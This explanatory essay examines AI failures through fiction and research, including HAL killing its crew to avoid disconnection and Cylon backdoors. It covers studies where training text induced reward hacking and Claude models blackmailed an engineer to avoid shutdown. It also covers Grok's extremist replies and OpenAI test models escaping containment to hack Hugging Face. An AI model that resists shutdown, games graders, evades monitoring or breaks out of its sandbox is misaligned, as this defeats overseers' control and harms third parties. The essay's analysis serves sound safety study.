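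This is good advice, because waiting 72 hours would show which computer is wrong, while their disagreement alone doesn't. The astronauts never finish the test. They privately agree to disconnect HAL if its prediction proves false, but HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them when he goes out to replace the part, then kills the three crew members in hibernation. The last astronaut, Bowman, disconnects it.

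The 1984 sequel, *2010*, attributes HAL's failure to conflicting instructions. HAL's designer, Chandra, had built it to process information without distorting or hiding anything, but officials then ordered it to conceal the real purpose of the mission from Bowman and his colleague. HAL could not do both. Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, which he wrote alongside the first film, had already blamed a similar conflict. HAL's hardware was working, and the fault was what requirements engineers call a specification error.

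The explanation also fits the twin's disagreement, if nobody had given the twin the secret orders. An engineer could check by giving the twin the same orders and seeing whether it began to make false predictions. In the first film, HAL announces the fault during a conversation about the odd secrecy surrounding the mission, which also hints at this explanation.

But the first film never confirms any of this. Its director, Stanley Kubrick, told an interviewer that HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility. Another possible reading is that HAL made an ordinary mistake and then killed to avoid being switched off. This would explain the murders without secret orders, since a computer determined to complete a mission has a reason to resist being disconnected. The conflicting orders seem to explain the false prediction better than they explain the murders.

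In *2010*, Chandra restarts HAL, and the new crew nearly repeat the original mistake by hiding from HAL that their escape plan will destroy its ship. HAL cooperates when Chandra finally tells it the truth. This supports Chandra's explanation, but it is only one trial, which the crew had no time to repeat.

### Fleets that fail together

At the start of the 2003 miniseries *Battlestar Galactica*, most of humanity's warships run the same navigation program. An agent of the Cylons, a race of hostile machines, has secretly built backdoors into it. When the Cylons attack, they use these backdoors to switch off the ships and then destroy them. Galactica survives because its commander has always refused to network its computers. Its newer fighters do run the program and lose power like the rest of the fleet's, so the crew have to fly old ones intended for a museum.

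The series accurately portrays the danger of a shared component. It portrays the drawbacks of avoiding one less fairly, because it begins on the day the commander's caution proves justified. For decades before that, his crew had presumably done slowly by hand what other crews did with a network.

*The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) has a funnier shared fault. The robots rounding up humanity malfunction when they try to decide whether the Mitchell family's pug is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread. The family uses this against one robot after another, and it realistically keeps working because the robots have the same software.

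The malfunction is less realistic. An image classifier gives each label a score, perhaps 40% for dog, 35% for pig and 25% for bread, and the robot's software could choose the highest, "dog". The robot would break down only if another part of the software had no rule for handling a low score, as Cloudflare's software had none for a file that was too long. More often, a real robot would treat the pug as bread and carry on. Television robots have been saying "does not compute" and breaking down over contradictions since the 1960s. Some early computers had trouble when a program divided by zero, but a language model with contradictory instructions usually produces an answer anyway.

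### What the stories leave out

Calvin's tests have unusually clear results. All the robots move, none moves, or only one does. If a standard robot instead rushed forward 95% of the time and the altered one 80% of the time, about three of the 62 standard robots would stay seated by chance in a single test, and the altered one would probably get up. To identify it with reasonable confidence, Calvin would need to test each robot roughly 100 times, or 6,300 trials in all. This is much closer to how Anthropic had to investigate complaints about Claude.

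Also, an attempted repair in these stories usually fails at once or ends the problem, whereas Waymo's hotfix may have only partly worked. Characters rarely check the other robots of the same model, release a correction to ten machines before the rest, or look at the failure rate a month later.

These works all focus more on causes than many robot stories do, so they don't show how often fiction portrays faulty instructions. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* refers to thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones, though this is an impression rather than a count.

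### Training models on text about bad AI

According to *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), the journalist Alex Reisner found that fiction made up about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA. If a model has learned from fiction that AIs deceive people and resist shutdown, it may do the same when a developer asks it to act as an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, but thinks the mechanism is probably real.

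An early test came from Anthropic in January 2025. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had a model write documents claiming that Claude often games its rewards, meaning it earns a high score without doing what the user wanted. The documents discussed this habit without demonstrating it. Training on them raised the rate of such behaviour in the largest model from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on documents claiming that Claude never does this lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic further training removed nearly all of the most worrying effects, such as deception and tampering with the code that graded the model's work, but some milder effects remained.

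Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text after software removed most of what it contained about AI. Two more received the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The synthetic documents included papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots. The team gave each model questions with one acceptable and one harmful answer. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful one.

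| Training text | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would score 50%. The documents about bad AI therefore moved the model from slightly better than chance to no better than chance, and made no difference on the questions they didn't cover. Removing text about AI had a clearer effect, which is the best evidence here that ordinary text does some harm. But the filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so we can't conclude from this result that stories caused the harm.

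The documents about good AI had by far the largest effect, and it lasted through further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from these documents chose the harmful answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had learned from ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had learned from extra documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary-text model after further training.

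Tice and colleagues also tried actual stories: 5,219 rewritten classics, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, and 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character. Both sets worked much worse than the documents about specific dilemmas, perhaps because so much of a story is plot and scenery. If so, a novel about a wicked robot may not teach a model much either.

### Conflicting results from OpenAI and Anthropic

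In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial repeat of this experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini. Engineers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On questions like those in the original experiment, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of realistic conversation, the "good" and "bad" copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the average scores did not differ significantly.

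OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make AI misbehaviour more prominent to a model. This could help the model learn good behaviour later, and would also explain why the extra documents about bad AI sometimes seemed to help.

Anthropic had more success in a different setting. In a fictional test, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs that it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. They found that Claude misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in it had a different name. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail,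 and many described difficult conversations with users.

This is good evidence that such training helps, but not that science fiction caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also nearly eliminated the misbehaviour by training a model on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, but that doesn't show that a lack of such conversations caused it. The effect of the name suggests that Claude fell back on something from its early training, which could have been thrillers, news or research papers about dangerous AI. A direct test would compare a model trained on science fiction with one trained without it. Anthropic nevertheless made a stronger claim in its public statement than in its technical one. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, it mainly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil.

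Good habits learned this way may also be easy to undo. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models assigned crews to trading voyages. One model was trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a fair charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, and the second model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as much as the first model did.

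The reverse was also true to some extent. A model that had learned from text about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time. That fell to 46% after it trained on a similar number of examples favouring the charter. A bad influence from stories might be equally easy to correct, if someone thinks to include the right examples. However, the setting was simple and fictional, and the team usually trained only one model per condition.

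### Characters that resemble the assistant

Stories can influence a model even if they aren't about machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who turned rude and in none of those with users who stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

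Models also learned more from some characters than from others. In one set of stories, helpful characters began to talk about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The model trained on these stories mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. If this applies to ordinary fiction, HAL may be a worse influence than the Cylons, because HAL is polite and useful until the crew threaten it. Nobody has tested that comparison. A small set of stories late in training also probably has much more effect than the same stories among hundreds of billions of words.

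The AI Futures Project similarly argues that people should not worry much about self-fulfilling misalignment. Its staff write scenarios about dangerous AI, so they have a stake in the question, but their main argument is reasonable. Claude generally behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a film robot, and its unwanted habits, such as flattery, come more often from rewards later in training. They also think one more story has almost no effect on a model that learns from nearly everything people have written.

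Models that behave like the machines in stories may do so for another reason. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that fictional AIs resist shutdown because doing so helps with almost any goal, and that a capable model could reach the same conclusion without reading about it. If so, taking the stories out of the training data would not stop models from resisting shutdown.

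Developers could still filter out the worst examples or label them as bad during training, as Transformer suggests. Labels may be more practical, because a model could learn to recognise similar stories that nobody had labelled. But a filter or label that covered only stories about AI would have missed all 100 of the stories that taught GPT-4.1 to sabotage rude users.

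## How companies, news and the public describe AI failures

After an AI system fails, the first explanation tends to come from the company responsible, and journalists and the public have to decide how much of it to believe. A single word can affect that decision. Calling the failure a "bug" makes it sound routine, while calling the system "rogue" makes it sound as if nobody could have prevented the failure.

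### Old instructions in Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused it that evening. Later that week the company apologised and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

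According to xAI, an update late on 7 July accidentally restored some instructions that engineers had retired. They affected how Grok interpreted people's posts and were live for 16 hours. Engineers then ran ablations, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's prompt, and identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

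These lines could explain much of the failure, because if someone in a conversation had posted hate speech, a reply in the same tone would contain more of it. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The July failure, eight weeks later, came from an update to other code, not an edit to the prompt, so the new review may not have covered it. Anthropic's 2025 promises had a similar weakness, because the next year's faults were in a different part of the product.

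### What "bug" explains

Grok's account later posted that "a bug" had let deprecated code turn it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". (This is not independent evidence. A language model can't inspect the software that runs it, and Grok was probably repeating xAI's statement.)

"Bug" is a fair word for how the instructions came back if engineers had retired them and an update restored them by accident, which would be an implementation fault. But the content of the instructions was a specification error, because somebody at xAI wrote them and a chatbot that follows them will offend people. Calling the whole episode a bug excuses the people who wrote and approved the instructions, as well as anyone who could have tested the update on a few hostile conversations before releasing it.

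Critics suspected a more deliberate cause and saw Grok's posts as a foreseeable result of wanting a less restrained chatbot. Days before the incident, Musk had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve Grok, and xAI had added a line to its public prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted that line on 8 July. That line is not among the three that xAI blamed, which counts against the critics if the ablations were sound. But xAI's explanation included no figures for how often Grok produced hate speech with and without each line.

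Because the three lines were "deprecated", Grok may have run with them before. If it did so without praising Hitler, something else must also have changed, perhaps the model or the rest of the prompt. Similarly, Waymo's rule about keeping out of the way did no known harm until engineers changed how the cars predicted traffic. xAI could test whether something else changed in Grok by giving the old lines to an older version. Outsiders could give them to another company's model, and if it only became rude, a full explanation would have to include Grok's training.

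Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts part of the responsibility on the users who provoked it. His explanation fits the replies in which someone asked for something vile, but Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references without any such request. xAI's later account fits these better, because the tone of a conversation could affect a reply even if nobody had asked for extremism.

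### Rogue AI or human failure

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The Western Journal's *Tech Giant Details How Its AI Went Haywire* reported that a model "went rogue". *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) gave the opposite description on Townhall, another conservative site, so the disagreement doesn't simply follow party lines. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called the episode a Rorschach test.

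Calling the break-in a human failure requires evidence that ordinary precautions would have prevented it or that people ignored warnings, and there is plenty of both. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, which the social scientist Hannes Cools called "a human decision" in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) reports that several security experts faulted the test environment. One of them, Martin Boone, said that an isolated environment should have no physical connection to the internet and that the incident should never have happened.

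Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the warnings began more than six weeks before the break-in. On 26 May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, an alert went off, and researchers connected it with agents that were using an internal tool as a message board. Staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the work two days later. The break-in began on 10 July. The Western Journal used the word "rogue", but it also reported OpenAI's statement that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That statement supports the paper's emphasis on corporate accountability.

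There is good evidence that the models went rogue, if the word means that nobody directed the attack. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told KTVU that the system did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". "Rogue" can also mean that the models had developed aims of their own, and the evidence for that is poor. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus points out that the system was following instructions and trying to cheat on a test, and had not set itself a high-level goal. He still considers the incident a serious warning.

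"Rogue" can also suggest that nobody could have controlled the models. This incident would be evidence of that only if the models had escaped from sound containment or kept going after a timely attempt to shut them down. But the containment was faulty, and OpenAI left the research models running until 23 July.

Only this last meaning excludes human failure. Shea-Blymyer, who had stressed how independently the models acted, later said that "the front door was left open" in several cases where they reached other companies' accounts. Whoever left the access open is responsible, but the models still entered the accounts. Closing that access protects those accounts, and the models should also be trained not to do the same elsewhere.

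The wording of these accounts matters most when people assign blame. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that "it went rogue" suggests the model is at fault, not the company, and that journalists on deadline tend to repeat such phrases. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, criticises early coverage for accepting the industry's version. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with what managers decided, which seems right, since a regulator can't fine a model. But they also argue that a model's outputs are just the result of human processes and decisions. This is true of every faulty product, so it doesn't help an engineer find which decision to change.

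Some people called the attack a marketing stunt. Platformer calls this ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models, the models hacked a partner, and law enforcement got involved. A company can still benefit from how people describe an accident, and it looks better if they say its model is dangerously clever than if they say it ignored the alerts.

### Whether misalignment is just a bug

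Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. This is hard to reconcile with Boone's view that better isolation would have been enough. They disagree partly about whether misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is just a bug.

The strongest argument for calling AI failures "just bugs" is that many known examples have ordinary causes. Suppose a shop trains an assistant to pass large refund requests to a person, but every refund above £500 in the training examples happens to come from a business customer. The model may learn to pass on requests from business customers instead of large requests, and nobody notices until a private customer asks for £800 and gets it automatically. The model now has an aim that its developers did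 not intend, because of a gap in the training examples. Testers can find the mistake by varying the refund size and customer type separately, then add the missing examples. ChatGPT's flattery had a similarly ordinary cause, since OpenAI had rewarded responses that users liked. If most misalignment is like this, engineers who test cars and computer chips already have many of the right methods.

The strongest argument against calling AI failures bugs is that debugging relies on a fault staying the same while engineers look for it. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only in the test, as Asimov's altered robot did, so passing the test would not show that the fault was gone.

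A capable model can also search for weaknesses. Suppose a garden fence has one loose panel in 1,000. A robot mower that bumps into one panel a day at random will take nearly three years, on average, to get out. A machine that is trying to get out can push every panel in an afternoon. The loose panel is an ordinary fault in both cases, but the second machine's owner has to find it before the machine does. OpenAI's agents were more like the second machine. Better isolation would probably have stopped them this time, but Toner's worry also applies to future barriers.

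An AI failure can be both a bug and misalignment, because "bug" describes where the failure comes from and "misalignment" describes what the system does. Calling it "just a bug" is doubtful because it implies that ordinary testing will be enough. If testers stop finding new failures, the system may be sound, the tests may have become too familiar, or the model may be recognising them. Engineers can narrow this down by testing both the current model and older saved versions in situations unlike any earlier test. If each version behaves a little better than the last in obvious tests but no better elsewhere, that is a reason for concern. This method would still miss a model that recognised every test.

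Neither "bug" nor "misaligned" is reliably the more honest word, because a company can use either to distract from what its staff did. xAI could use "bug" this way about what its staff had written, and OpenAI could use "misaligned" about the alerts its staff had overridden.

### Blaming all AI for one failure

A failure can also affect how people see systems that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had miscalculated her hours, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, working for the state of Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

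| Failure in the article | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, nationally representative sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud checks, technology experts | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. When d is 0.35, a randomly chosen person from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time. This effect is modest, but it appeared in every experiment and was no weaker among people who did well on a 16-question test about AI.

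Longoni and colleagues think the reason is that people see algorithms as much alike. In the unemployment experiment, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 versus 4.46). In another experiment, some participants read that different states' algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common. The gap between algorithms and people then shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. However, these participants also read that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which comes close to telling them what to answer.

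The effect also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. People may still have been generalising but trusted the human oversight.

These main comparisons lack a group that read about no failure. Some of the gap could therefore come from a lower opinion of algorithms that participants already held, though the result about contractors makes this less likely to explain all of it. The experiments also measured what people said they would do. After reading about an algorithm's failure, participants said they were less willing to apply for disability benefits (effect size 0.27) and family assistance (0.55), but nobody had to give up real money.

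Generalising from one system's failure to others is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues consider it unlikely that government systems resemble one another, because agencies use different contractors or build their own. But two contractors may use the same underlying model, and even separately built models often make the same mistakes. Someone in Kentucky who hears about a failure in Arkansas therefore has good reason to ask who supplied the software.

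### One bad assistant called Ezal

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied judgements of morality rather than competence. Some participants read about a human or AI office assistant who deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with work. Others read about an assistant who installed ordinary software. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to behave immorally.

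In the first experiment, 720 participants answered questions about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants answered questions about AIs and humans in general.

| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
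| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, one bad assistant damaged the reputation of both AIs and humans, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. In the second, it damaged the reputation of AIs but not of humans. Participants also became less inclined to think that AIs in general deserve moral concern. The difference between the AI and human results was small and accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

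The term "double standard" fits how much the ratings changed better than it fits the ratings themselves. Even after reading about a malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally. They may also have had good reason to change their minds more about AIs than about humans. For example, if someone has known 1,000 honest people and ten honest AIs, and then meets one dishonest person and one dishonest AI, 0.1% of the people they have known are dishonest, compared with 9% of the AIs.

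Between experiments, Manoli and colleagues changed the name, the breadth of the groups, and whether each participant rated both groups, so they can't tell which change protected humans' reputation. They also excluded roughly a fifth of the people they recruited, many of whom failed checks such as identifying whether the assistant was an AI or a human. Ezal sabotages colleagues on purpose, whereas real faults seldom have such a clear motive, so an ordinary software fault could have a smaller effect.

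Blaming the software may also protect the company that uses it. Longoni and colleagues cite work by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi in which people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm. A company that blames its AI might therefore lose less trust while other companies' systems lose more. Neither set of experiments tested both effects together in a real incident such as Grok's.

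### The outages of November 2026

People can also infer a common cause when several failures happen close together. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a run of outages disrupted email, payments and air travel. An analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) found that it was probably the worst since August 2013. Some Americans bought up food, water and batteries. Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was all a coincidence, it was "like the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", as The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* reported.

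The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The official explanations differ:

| Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix, combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
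| Federal Aviation Administration | A router that flooded the network during a cable replacement |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected its internal hardware |
| Apple | An internal update |
| National Security Agency | A software patch during scheduled maintenance |

Whether the timing is suspicious depends on how often large outages normally happen. If they are independent and average one a fortnight, five or more would fall in the same week about once in 110 years. At an average of one a week, this would happen about once every five years. It also depends on what counts as large. The hotel chain Marriott had website sign-in problems that week, and in a quieter month few people would have added them to a national list.

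AI may still have contributed indirectly to the outages. AI tools are finding far more flaws in software, so engineers are installing far more patches, some of which break things. Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). If extra patching doubled the rate of large outages from one every two weeks to one a week, weeks with five or more would become about 20 times as common. AI could then have made such a week much more likely even if, as officials said, the outages had no fault or attacker in common.

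The stated causes only partly support this. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to a patch, but the aviation authority's contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre. Microsoft said AI and agents did not cause its outage, though it has not explained what its network fix was for. The Week cites a report that experts attribute most of the outages to attempts to repair flaws found by AI. That claim goes well beyond what the organisations have disclosed. Checking it would require finding out whether each outage began with a security patch and, if so, whether AI had found the flaw.
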